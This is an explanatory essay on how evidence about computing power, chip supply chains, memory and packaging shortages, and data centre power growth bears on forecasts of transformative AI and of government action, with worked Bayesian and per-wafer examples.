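# How Evidence About Computing Power Changes Forecasts of Advanced AI and of Government Action

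## What compute is and how evidence about it can change a forecast

Compute, short for computing power, means both a stock of chips and the calculations they do. Training the strongest AI systems takes more of it every year. Some parts of the chip supply chain depend on one company. *What you need to know about AI chips*, a primer from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, traces nearly all leading-edge AI chips to TSMC, which manufactures mainly in Taiwan. Chip factories, data centres and power stations are large, costly and slow to build, so outsiders can count them and often see them coming years ahead, which nobody can do with a new idea for training a model.

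Forecasters use facts about compute to inform two estimates. The first is the date of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. A careful forecaster gives probabilities over years ("30% by 2030") rather than a single date. The second is the chance that governments will act on the development of such systems, which means little unless the forecaster specifies which government, what action and by when. The two estimates depend on each other because a ban could delay transformative AI, and an early arrival would leave governments less time to act.

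### Basic terms

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. *Transformative AI and Compute* (Heim, 2021) likens a count of operations to a distance, and FLOP per second to the speed of the vehicle, which determines how long the journey takes. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Mixing up the two causes a good deal of confusion.

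AI chips differ so much in speed that analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's rated speed by that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers (short, imprecise numbers that much AI work tolerates), according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Real performance can differ from these rated speeds. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, on Epoch AI's estimate, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had the use of roughly 1.7 million.

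Training sets a model's internal numbers by running the model on examples and correcting it. Figures for training compute usually cover only the final run, not the trial runs before it. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, and a single use takes far less compute than training. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) counted about 1.5 billion FLOP to pass one picture through the network. Training passed 1.2 million pictures through it 90 times, using three times as much compute per picture because each pass also needed a backward pass to make corrections. The total was about 5×10^17 FLOP, more than 300 million times the compute needed to classify one picture. But users run inference many times, and OpenAI believed even in 2018 that most neural-network compute went to inference.

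The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of known runs, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, a billion times as much as AlexNet's. A single H100 running at its full rated speed would take about 8,000 years to do that much computation. A million H100s running at a third of their rated speed, a common assumption about real use, would take about nine days.

All of these terms measure what goes into AI. A widely used measure of what AI can do is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which a model is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. A one-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take an expert an hour, not that the model works for an hour. METR's estimates run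 from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR calls its measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable.

### A short history

This line of work began in 2018, when OpenAI researchers estimated the training compute of well-known systems from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go. They found a 300,000-fold increase, with a doubling every 3.4 months. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that transistor counts double every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period. Where a paper did not report the number of operations, the researchers multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation of one third, and hoped the result would be accurate to within a factor of two or three. They chose compute because it was "unusually quantifiable",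 whereas progress in algorithms and data is hard to track.

Within two months, Carey (2018) asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long anyone could afford such growth. According to Heim, Carey assumed a spending cap of 1% of US GDP per project and concluded that the trend would end 3.5 to 10 years after 2018. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later argued that compute could not keep growing at that rate, that growth might already be slowing, and that policymakers should prioritize talented researchers over outspending rivals on compute.

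Heim's 2021 series used a dataset of 57 systems and found that compute doubled every 6.2 months between 2012 and mid-2021. For the years covered by the OpenAI study, the same data gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, so the slower figure came mostly from the newer years rather than from a different way of counting. Only three later systems in the dataset had used more compute than AlphaGo Zero. The second part of the series incorporates hardware prices and spending into a forecast of transformative AI, and the third part discusses governing compute.

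Epoch AI has since done much of the measuring. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, told Daniel Filan in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* that he and a colleague started by recording the training resources behind about a hundred papers. By November 2026, the database in its *AI scaling* held over 3,700 models. Developers now publish fewer details, so Epoch AI has to estimate some entries from indirect evidence. For Google's Gemini Ultra, it made one estimate from the chips Google probably had and another from the model's test scores. Both came to roughly 5×10^25 FLOP, though Sevilla warned that the figure could be off by a factor of five.

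Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. CSET was therefore right that the earlier pace of roughly tenfold a year would not last. But scaling has still continued rapidly for years, mostly through increased spending. Sevilla told Filan in 2024 that hardware efficiency was improving by only around 35% a year.

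### From a hardware fact to a probability

A fact about hardware can enter a forecast as an input to a model. Some forecasters use the price of compute, the money available to buy it and the gain in algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a given amount of compute produces) to calculate the year in which compute, adjusted for efficiency, will reach the amount they think transformative AI needs. If chips get cheaper, the model gives an earlier date, but anyone who rejects the model can reject that change too.

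The same fact can also serve as evidence, and then the forecaster asks how much more probable it was under one hypothesis than under another. The rule works on odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the news if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the news if it is false)

In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 30% chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2030, which is odds of 3:7. Chip makers then announce a large expansion, and she judges the announcement twice as likely if transformative AI will arrive by 2030 as if it won't. This doubles her odds to 6:7, which is a probability of 6/13, or 46%.

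Only the ratio matters, so news with chances of 80% and 40% in the two worlds changes her forecast exactly as much as news with chances of 2% and 1%. The ratio is also the weak point of the calculation, because nobody has a record of past fast and slow worlds from which to measure it. If she had judged it to be 1.2, she would have ended at 34%. A second announcement with a ratio of two would raise her forecast from 46% to 63%, but only if it provided evidence separate from the first. A record order at a memory maker and a record quarter at TSMC may both reflect the same purchase.

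Faster growth in compute also does not always point to an earlier date for advanced AI. In 2018 people already knew roughly what AI systems could do, so learning how much compute had gone into that progress left less of the progress for better algorithms to explain. *On AI and Compute* considers this argument, made by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, and agrees that the default response is to lower one's estimate of algorithmic progress, with some leeway to raise one's estimate of capability instead. Garfinkel was also pessimistic because the trend would soon have to stop. The essay replies that compute in AI systems might pass that of the human brain before then. Whether the 2018 finding should have moved a forecast earlier depends a good deal on how much weight one gives that milestone.

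### Why only surprises count

An event that a forecaster fully expected gives her no reason to change her mind. Suppose that the expansion in the invented case had an 80% chance in the fast world and a 40% chance in the slow one. Before the announcement, she should have put its overall probability at 52%. If the announcement comes, her probability of the fast world rises from 30% to 46%. The chance of no announcement was 20% in the fast world and 60% in the slow one, so if none comes, the odds of the fast world fall to 1:7 and her probability drops to 12.5%. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average 30%, so her original forecast already accounts for the expected news.

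The more strongly a forecaster expects an event, the less her forecast can change when it happens. Her new probability for an outcome cannot exceed her old one divided by the probability she gave the event. If she was 95% sure that a data centre would open, its opening cannot raise a 30% forecast above 31.6%. Its failure to open could change her forecast much more.

In June 2026, Epoch AI published a list of large data centres with their expected dates. The record for computing capacity at a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The list put SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100-equivalents from July 2026, with nothing meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. Two sites, QTS Cedar Rapids at 3.5 million and Meta's Hyperion at 3.7 million, would then return the record to its trend around the turn of 2028. A forecaster who adopted that list would already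 expect a year without a new record and then Hyperion opening on schedule, so neither would be a reason to change her forecast. A site of three million H100-equivalents in early 2027 would be unexpected and could change it. A year's delay at Cedar Rapids could also change it, but by less, because Epoch AI considers delays more likely than speed-ups. A two-month delay is within the error Epoch AI allows on its dates.

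The same evidence can surprise one person and not another. Filan recalled a story Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in about 2021, in which the best model of 2024 took 5×10^25 FLOP to train, the same figure Epoch AI later estimated for Gemini Ultra. A reader who had adopted Kokotajlo's path learned nothing new about the date from that estimate, but a reader who had expected scaling to stall by then learned something. The match is also some evidence for a separate hypothesis, that Kokotajlo forecasts compute well. Writing down the assumed path, as AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* does for a scenario of very rapid AI progress, makes it much easier to tell later which facts should change a forecast.

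Some apparent surprises only reflect a change in what is being measured. Epoch AI has estimated that the total stock of AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In October 2026 it found that quarterly additions to capacity had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge of roughly sixfold in 2023. The two figures measure different things, and only the first covers the 2023 surge, so the drop from 3.3 to 2.5 does not show a sudden slowdown.

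### What governments might do, and whether in time

The phrase "government action" covers five kinds of action, which can have opposing effects. Support means subsidies, public computing centres or faster permits for power. Denial means keeping chips, or the machines that make them, from rivals. The United States has tried to do this to China since October 2022 with export controls on advanced AI chips. Oversight lets developers keep building but requires them to report, test or submit to inspection. Several governments attach such duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. Restraint means limiting or halting the training itself. Takeover means the state assumes ownership or command of the leading projects.

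These acts also affect the date of transformative AI differently. Support tends to bring it forward and restraint tends to delay it. Denial may slow a rival without slowing the leader, and a takeover could move the date either way. A single probability for "government action" would hide these differences. The same evidence may also make one act more likely and another less likely. For example, proof that compute decides who leads in AI would make support and denial more attractive to a government, and perhaps make restraint less attractive.

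For each of these acts, a forecaster has to judge whether a government could do it (ability), whether it would choose to (willingness) and whether it would do so before the AI systems exist (timeliness). The chance of effective action is the product of these three probabilities, each conditional on the ones before. With invented figures of 80% for ability, 30% for willingness and 50% for timeliness, that chance is 12%. If new evidence on how easily officials can trace chips made ability certain, it would rise only to 15%. Facts about the supply chain bear most directly on ability, because chips are physical objects that few companies make. A forecaster who concludes that governments will control chips because they could has left out willingness, which has the lowest probability in this example.

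Growth in compute also affects whether government action is timely. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a law that takes two years from first draft to entry into force will apply to training runs 25 times as large as those its drafters considered. One answer is to create the powers in advance, and *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) includes a segment on legal authority to intervene quickly. Slow construction also helps by giving officials notice. An official who read Epoch AI's list in June 2026 had about a year and a half's notice of the Hyperion site at its projected size, which is less than the two years the law in this example would take.

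## How AI chips are made and what limits their supply

An AI chip takes a few months to make on an existing production line, but building a new line can take years. The number of AI chips that companies can buy next year therefore depends mostly on how much capacity their suppliers decided to build some time ago. Forecasters can estimate that number much better if they know which supplier is furthest behind demand.

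### From design to server

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the world's AI chips, and Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the total computing power, by Epoch AI's count. All four leave the manufacturing to others. A factory can make as many copies of a finished design as its materials allow, so design does not itself limit the number of chips, but it does determine how much of each scarce part a chip uses. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, while its B300, which made up 63% of Nvidia's unit sales by late 2025, has 288, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components.

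Manufacturing begins with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Lithography machines print the circuits onto it with light, layer by layer. The finest layers require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Equipment is now one of the limits on chip supply. Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* that TSMC was short of machines for making advanced chips, and that the machine makers blamed shortages at their own suppliers. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, was speaking of equipment in general, so the machines in short supply may not be ASML's.

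TSMC makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. It has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced processes, which the industry labels 3 to 5 nanometres. A new factory takes years to build and bring into production. TSMC started work on its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. Output can still jump in a single year when factories planned earlier start production. Epoch AI's estimates of world production add up to about 2.5 million advanced wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. The supply of logic dies was not the main limit on AI chip production in those years, but it has become tighter since.

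Memory is now the part that most clearly limits the output of AI chips. It comes from three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM, the working memory found in every computer. The stacks sit right beside the logic die so that the processor spends less time waiting for data. SK Hynix's chairman, Chey Tae-won, has said that adequate wafer supply will take "at least four to five years" to build, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. He was referring to the time the industry needs to catch up with demand, which is longer than the time needed to build one factory.

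Advanced packaging joins the memory to the logic. In TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the logic die and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity much faster than companies expand logic or memory factories. Industry analysts estimate that it grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. Packaging limited output in late 2024 and early 2025, but the shortage has eased since.

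The finished chips are assembled into servers with circuit boards, networking equipment and cooling. Wei named Hon Hai, Asustek and Wistron among the Taiwanese companies behind the AI supply chain. Server assembly needs no EUV machines, so new lines should be quicker to set up. But Epoch AI's data cover components only up to the chip package, and there is no comparable measure of server shortages. Wei told reporters that supply restrictions "are everywhere" and listed testing, cooling and power among the industry's needs.

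### One wafer, worked through

Nvidia gives the area of the H100's logic die as 814 square millimetres, which is very large for a chip. Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 millimetres of a wafer are unusable, leaving a disc 294 millimetres across. Dividing the disc's area by the die's gives 83, but rectangles fit badly into a circle, and a standard approximation subtracts the partial dies at the edge:

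dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

With d = 294 and A = 814, the result is about 60.

Many of the 60 dies will not work, because one flaw can ruin a die and a larger die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI puts yields (the share of dies that pass testing) at 50% to 85% for the most advanced processes. At 65%, a middle value chosen for this example, the wafer gives 39 good dies. Packaging then destroys a few more. With a packaging yield of 97%, in the middle of Epoch AI's range for the H100's type of package, 38 finished chips remain. The total would be 28 at the low ends of both ranges and 50 at the high ends.

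TSMC charges about $17,500 for such a wafer, so the logic in each chip costs about $460. Epoch AI estimates that all the components of an H200, which has the same die and more memory, cost $3,480. The logic is therefore about 13% of the component cost, close to the share Epoch AI finds for AI chips as a whole. Memory accounted for 63% by the end of 2025.

The H200s made from the same logic wafer also need memory and packaging. For 38 H200s at 141 gigabytes each, Nvidia needs about 5,400 gigabytes of HBM, plus a little more to replace memory lost in failed packages. A die with six memory stacks around it takes up nearly twice the area of the die alone, so fewer than 30 packages fit on a packaging wafer, and the good dies from one logic wafer need at least 1.3 packaging wafers. TSMC had far less packaging capacity, relative to its logic capacity, than that ratio requires. In 2025, by Epoch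 AI's count, the world had capacity for roughly 600,000 packaging wafers and over three million advanced logic wafers.

### Which part runs out first

A much-repeated estimate reflects that mismatch. Epoch AI estimated in March 2026 that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, with HBM measured by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. A later version of the model has about 90% for HBM, 87% for packaging and 10% for logic. The versions differ partly in timing. The later one counts a logic wafer when TSMC finishes it, about ten weeks before the chip is sold, while the earlier one used a date 16 weeks before the sale, when TSMC was producing less.

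Hardly anyone except AI chip designers buys HBM or CoWoS packaging, so these four companies would take most of both even in a glut, and their high share does not by itself prove a shortage. The better evidence of scarcity is that SK Hynix and Micron had sold all the HBM they could make for the year, and that TSMC's chief executive repeatedly said packaging was sold out through 2025 and into 2026. The four companies' low share of logic is more informative. TSMC's advanced lines were busy too, but mostly with processors for phones, PCs and networking equipment. AI designers who wanted more logic could outbid other customers, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out, but they had to wait for new capacity to get more packaging or HBM.

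A chip needs all three parts, so the scarcest one limits output. On the later shares, if the four designers had bought all the HBM that others used in 2025, they could have made about 11% more chips (1 ÷ 0.90). The total supply of packaging would have allowed 15% more, and that of logic ten times as many. A forecaster who heard in 2025 that TSMC was about to produce 30% more logic wafers should hardly have changed her estimate of that year's AI chip output. If she had heard the same about HBM, she should have raised her estimate by only 15%, because packaging would then have run out. These numbers assume that chip designs stay the same. In practice, Nvidia could make more chips by putting less memory on each, which would somewhat reduce their performance.

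The limiting part also changes, sometimes within months. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next quarter. TSMC then expanded capacity, and the designers' share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. Their share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Newer chips carried more memory, and American export controls had largely removed Chinese buyers from the market. The quarterly estimates are uncertain because they depend on assumptions about when each chip used up its parts. Epoch AI has more confidence in the annual totals.

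Forecasts of the world's chip stock, such as the one in AI 2027, can go wrong by projecting growth in the supply of the part that limited production last year when a different part now limits it.

### The memory shortage of 2026

By 2026 the memory shortage had spread well beyond AI. HBM and ordinary DRAM draw on the same supply of wafers, and HBM sells for roughly 30% more, so memory makers have shifted production towards it. Engadget cites a JP Morgan forecast that DRAM prices would be 400% higher at the end of 2026 than in 2024. PC shipments have fallen. A Samsung executive said in September that HBM could account for nearly 30% of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% in 2026.

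AI companies could take logic chips from other products, while the extra memory they needed had to be built. That contrast is now weaker, because they are taking memory from phones and PCs as well, but much less memory is left to take. Engadget reports a projection that AI data centres will use roughly 70% of the world's DRAM in 2026. Taking all the rest would give them about 43% more, well below what one year of growth in AI computing has recently required. After that, they could only get further growth from new factories or from chips that do more with less memory.

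All three suppliers expect the shortage to last. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, has warned investors that memory will be a good deal scarcer over the next two years than it was in 2026. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, forecast in July that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history. Chey expects production to fall 20% short of demand until at least 2030. Their customers' behaviour is better evidence than these forecasts, because companies negotiating prices have an interest in predicting shortages. Micron has reportedly sold 75% of its 2027 HBM, at prices well above those of 2026. According to the Korean firm KB Securities, Samsung has sold almost 80% of its 2027 memory output, much of it in five-year contracts. Epoch AI notes reports that large customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV machines to go in them,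 which few buyers would do if they expected plenty of memory within a year or two.

Not everyone expects the memory shortage to last. Acer's chief executive thinks that cheap Chinese memory could stop prices rising in 2027. In October 2026, a South Korean newspaper drove down memory shares by quoting experts who expected a large increase in supply in 2029. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, also points to the risk of later overcapacity. Memory has swung between shortage and glut before, and all three makers are expanding at once. The two sides do not disagree much about 2027, though, and it is quite possible that memory will limit the supply of AI chips through 2028 and be plentiful a year later. Forecasts for 2030 should probably not assume that the growth rate of the shortage years will continue until then.

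TSMC's position is less clear. Wei said in June 2026, at the meeting Wang covered, that TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck" and that supply was "a little bit tight" because demand had outstripped it. He called the year's growth "insane" and said TSMC was speeding up its expansion. He was much more hopeful than the memory makers, and expected supply and demand to balance eventually because the industry would not want a third year of pain. Epoch AI expects HBM to remain the bottleneck through 2027 and advanced logic to become a more serious one over the next few years, as designs such as Nvidia's Rubin move to the 3-nanometre process. Apple alone probably uses more 3-nanometre wafers than the four AI designers together, so they can still bid for capacity that Apple now uses. But Apple can bid too, and each further doubling of AI's share will be harder to get than the last.

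### Counting chips from company accounts

Chip designers do not publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers, mostly from financial reports. It takes the revenue of the business segment that includes AI chips, subtracts revenue from other products, divides the rest by an estimated price per chip, and multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed.

Epoch AI's estimate of Google's chip supply in the first quarter of 2026 depends on several assumptions. Google does not report sales of its TPU chips, since it mostly uses them itself, but it buys them through Broadcom, which reports revenue. Broadcom told investors to expect $10.7 billion of AI revenue in its second fiscal quarter. About 40% of that would be networking equipment, leaving $6.42 billion for custom chips. Epoch AI assumed that Google accounted for 85% of this, or about $5.46 billion. It then used chip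 prices and a guess at the mix of models to convert that revenue into 441,000 chips, with a 90% interval from 261,000 to 628,000. Around 310,000 of them were the newer TPUv7, at about 2.3 H100-equivalents each, and 131,000 were the older v6e, at a little over 0.9 each. The total was about 830,000 H100-equivalents, but an error in the mix would change it even if the revenue figure were right.

Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia are firmer than those for Amazon and the Chinese company Huawei. For the last quarter of 2023, it estimates 422,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s, with an interval from 356,000 to 501,000. It marks part of its Amazon estimate as speculative and warns readers not to take its Huawei ranges too literally, because it has no revenue model for Huawei's chips.

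In April 2025 the United States blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory, which companies value at what it cost to make. Epoch AI divided the write-off by its own estimate of an H20's component cost and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matched independent reports. The match supports the cost estimates, but not the assumptions about prices and product mix behind the sales figures.

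Chips can also be made, sold and used in different quarters. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025. Those chips had already used up logic, HBM and packaging, so they count toward components used but not yet toward sales.

### How fast the supply of computing power is growing

Epoch AI has measured 2.5-fold yearly growth in quarterly sales since 2024, which means sales double every nine months. Its January 2026 table shows an earlier surge in 2023, when quarterly sales rose from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to about 534,000 a year later. Nearly all of that increase came from Nvidia's H100, whose sales rose from 32,000 a quarter to 422,000.

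The higher figure, 3.3-fold a year since 2022, is the growth rate of the total stock, meaning all chips sold so far. After a surge in sales, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for several years because it was so small before the surge. The table below shows this with hypothetical sales that start at 1, grow sixfold in 2023 and then grow 2.5-fold every year.

| Year | Sales in the year | Growth in sales | Total stock | Growth in stock |
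|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2023 | 6 | 6× | 7 | 7× |
| 2024 | 15 | 2.5× | 22 | 3.1× |
| 2025 | 37.5 | 2.5× | 59.5 | 2.7× |
| 2026 | 93.8 | 2.5× | 153.3 | 2.6× |

Between 2022 and 2025, the stock in this example grows 3.9-fold a year on average, although sales have grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock's growth will slow towards 2.5-fold a year without anything new happening in the factories. Epoch AI's estimates of the real figures for 2025 follow this pattern, with the stock tripling while newly installed computing power was 2.7 times that of 2024.

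Epoch AI's estimates also start at different times for different companies: 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for everyone else. AMD, Amazon and Huawei first appear in the January table in the first quarter of 2024, when they together supplied about 25% of the computing power. Growth calculated from the table's totals would therefore count their arrival in the data as new production. An older Epoch AI estimate, which covers only Nvidia's chips and goes back to 2019, put the stock's growth at only 2.3-fold a year. Growth in recent sales is the better guide to next year's supply, while the total stock measures how much computing power is available to use.

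Better chips account for a good part of the 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar rose about 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025. If that pace continued, spending on chips would need to grow only about 1.7-fold a year to produce 2.5-fold growth in computing power. Better chips also help with the component shortages. Analysts expected TSMC's packaging capacity to reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up about 40% in a year, after nearly doubling in 2025. Computing power can grow faster than that only if each packaging wafer carries more of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled, to two million H100-equivalents, because more of them were powerful models.

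Rated speed doesn't measure everything newer chips can do. The same list includes a finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. That comparison uses an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. A forecast based on H100-equivalents would underestimate how much AI the world can run, at least for that year.

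It is unclear whether growth is now slowing further. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips. Nvidia has started to ship its new Rubin chips but had recorded no sales of them by the end of its July quarter. If quarterly growth stays low after Nvidia records Rubin sales, the pause will no longer explain it, and the memory shortage will be an obvious possible cause.

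## Electric power, data centres and the size of a single cluster

A company that has bought AI chips still needs a building with enough electricity and cooling to run them. To train a model, it must also connect the chips into a cluster, a group of machines wired together closely enough to work on the same model at once. The size of a developer's largest cluster helps determine how much compute it can put into one training run, because few developers want to wait much longer than a few months for a run to finish.

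### Why training has favoured single sites

Training proceeds in steps, and in each step the chips correct the model's internal numbers using a new batch of examples. The simplest way to use many chips is to give each group a complete copy of the model and a different share of the examples. The groups then average their corrections before the next step, because otherwise the copies would diverge and each would be poorly trained. The largest models don't fit in one chip's memory, so developers also split each copy across many chips, which exchange intermediate results many times within a step. Chips do no useful work while they wait for data, and one slow connection can hold up the whole cluster.

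Fast connections are much easier to build over short distances, so builders pack the chips together. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips in a cabinet a little over two metres tall, and its processors use over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips and release the heat outdoors. Building on one campus also means seeking approval in only one place and having fewer long-distance links that can fail during a run.

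### From chips to gigawatts

The site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, shows how much electricity this takes. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that in March 2026 it had 686,000 H100-equivalents and 910 megawatts of IT power, meaning the power capacity for the computers and their network. Cooling and power conversion need more on top, for which Epoch AI normally allows 20% at a company like Amazon:

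910 MW × 1.2 ≈ 1.1 GW

1.1 GW ÷ 686,000 ≈ 1.6 kW per H100-equivalent

This is peak capacity, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of it. The figure is close to the 1.5 kilowatts per chip at SpaceXAI's first Colossus site, which in early 2025 needed about 300 megawatts for 200,000 actual H100s and H200s. New Carlisle instead uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, each with about 0.6 times the computing speed of an H100.

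Newer chips need less power for the same computing speed. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 0.84 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's second site, against 1.33 at New Carlisle. Even with a 40% allowance for overheads, the Colossus 2 figure is only about 1.2 kilowatts. A gigawatt therefore supports roughly 630,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle and 850,000 at Colossus 2. A forecaster who uses an old ratio to convert a new site's power into compute will underestimate the compute.

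### How fast the largest sites are growing

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is now the largest known AI data centre. In late November 2026 Epoch AI put it at 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1.246 gigawatts of IT power, or 1.5 to 1.9 gigawatts including overheads. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was second in computing capacity, with just over a million H100-equivalents. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

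*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the longest record of this growth. It covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, with data mostly from company announcements, an existing ranking of supercomputers and Epoch AI's database of models. A system was included if it used AI chips, was on one campus and had at least 1% of the leading system's performance when it started running. The paper measures the trend at the top using the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

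The performance of these leading systems, in 16-bit arithmetic, grew 2.5-fold a year, with the number of chips and the performance of each chip both growing about 1.6-fold. Power needs doubled every year, and hardware costs grew almost as fast. If those trends hold, the leading system of 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, but it includes about half the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs.

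Epoch AI found that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which implies growth of 3.3-fold a year, faster than the 2.5-fold found by Pilz and colleagues. Some of the difference comes from what each analysis counts. The 2.5-fold figure includes government and university machines, which grew more slowly than company machines, and leaves out the speed that newer chips gain from using shorter numbers. When Pilz and colleagues counted only company systems and used each chip's fastest common number format, growth was 3.0-fold.

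The two analyses also cover different periods. Epoch AI fitted its line to ten record-setting data points from less than two years of heavy spending. When it varied those data at random within their likely errors, the estimated growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, so the newer data do not establish that growth has sped up.

Power grows more slowly than compute because chips become more efficient. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for power at a single site had doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Dividing the 3.3-fold yearly growth in computing speed by 2.3 gives a 1.4-fold yearly gain in computing speed per watt, close to the 1.34-fold gain in the older study.

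The largest sites have grown faster than the older trend implied. Extending that trend gave 500,000 H100-equivalents for the leading system in June 2026 and a million a year later, but Colossus 2 had 1.1 million by mid-2026. The comparison is imperfect because a data centre may contain several separate clusters, while the older study tried to count systems that could each train a large model.

Epoch AI's projection has needed small corrections in both directions. In June, Epoch expected two more buildings at New Carlisle to be running that month, but it now dates them to October. Colossus 2 has grown by about a third since the summer, which should be a modest surprise to a forecaster who had expected no new record before the second half of 2027. That growth puts the record almost exactly on the seven-month trend, which gives about 1.45 million H100-equivalents for late November.

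What happens by 2030 depends partly on how long developers let training runs last. With EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, Epoch AI forecast the power needed for the largest single run from three trends:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and energy efficiency and the length of training runs each grow 1.4-fold, the power required grows about 2.3-fold, close to the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured. But many runs already exceed 100 days, and developers don't want to spend a year training a model with methods that may be outdated by the end. Epoch AI therefore expects run length to grow only 10–20% a year. At 15%, power would have to grow 2.8-fold a year to sustain the same growth in compute. The forecast is that the largest run in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, although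 developers who cannot lengthen their runs might accept slower growth in compute instead.

### Supplying a gigawatt

Most large sites eventually connect to the public grid. The utility has to make sure its lines and power stations can carry the load, and someone has to build a substation, where transformers bring the voltage down to a level the site can use. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, so a developer has to commit to buying them well before the chips arrive.

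Grid power can arrive much later than the chips. Colossus 1 started up in September 2024, four months after the first mobile gas generators reached the site, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. By May 2025 it was receiving 150 megawatts from the grid, about half of what it needed, and xAI had requested another 150. Based on satellite images, Cleanview believes the site's second substation is now complete.

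Some companies therefore generate their own power, at least at first. The plan for Abilene was to start with gas turbines at the site and add grid power later. Cleanview has identified roughly 90 gigawatts of on-site generation in data-centre projects, but only about 2 gigawatts were running in mid-2026, including about 1.5 at the two Colossus sites. Around 1% of the total was under construction, another 36% had permits, and the rest was only announced or in early planning. Cleanview expected about 3 gigawatts to be running by the end of 2026. The announcements are therefore poor evidence of how much power will be available in 2027.

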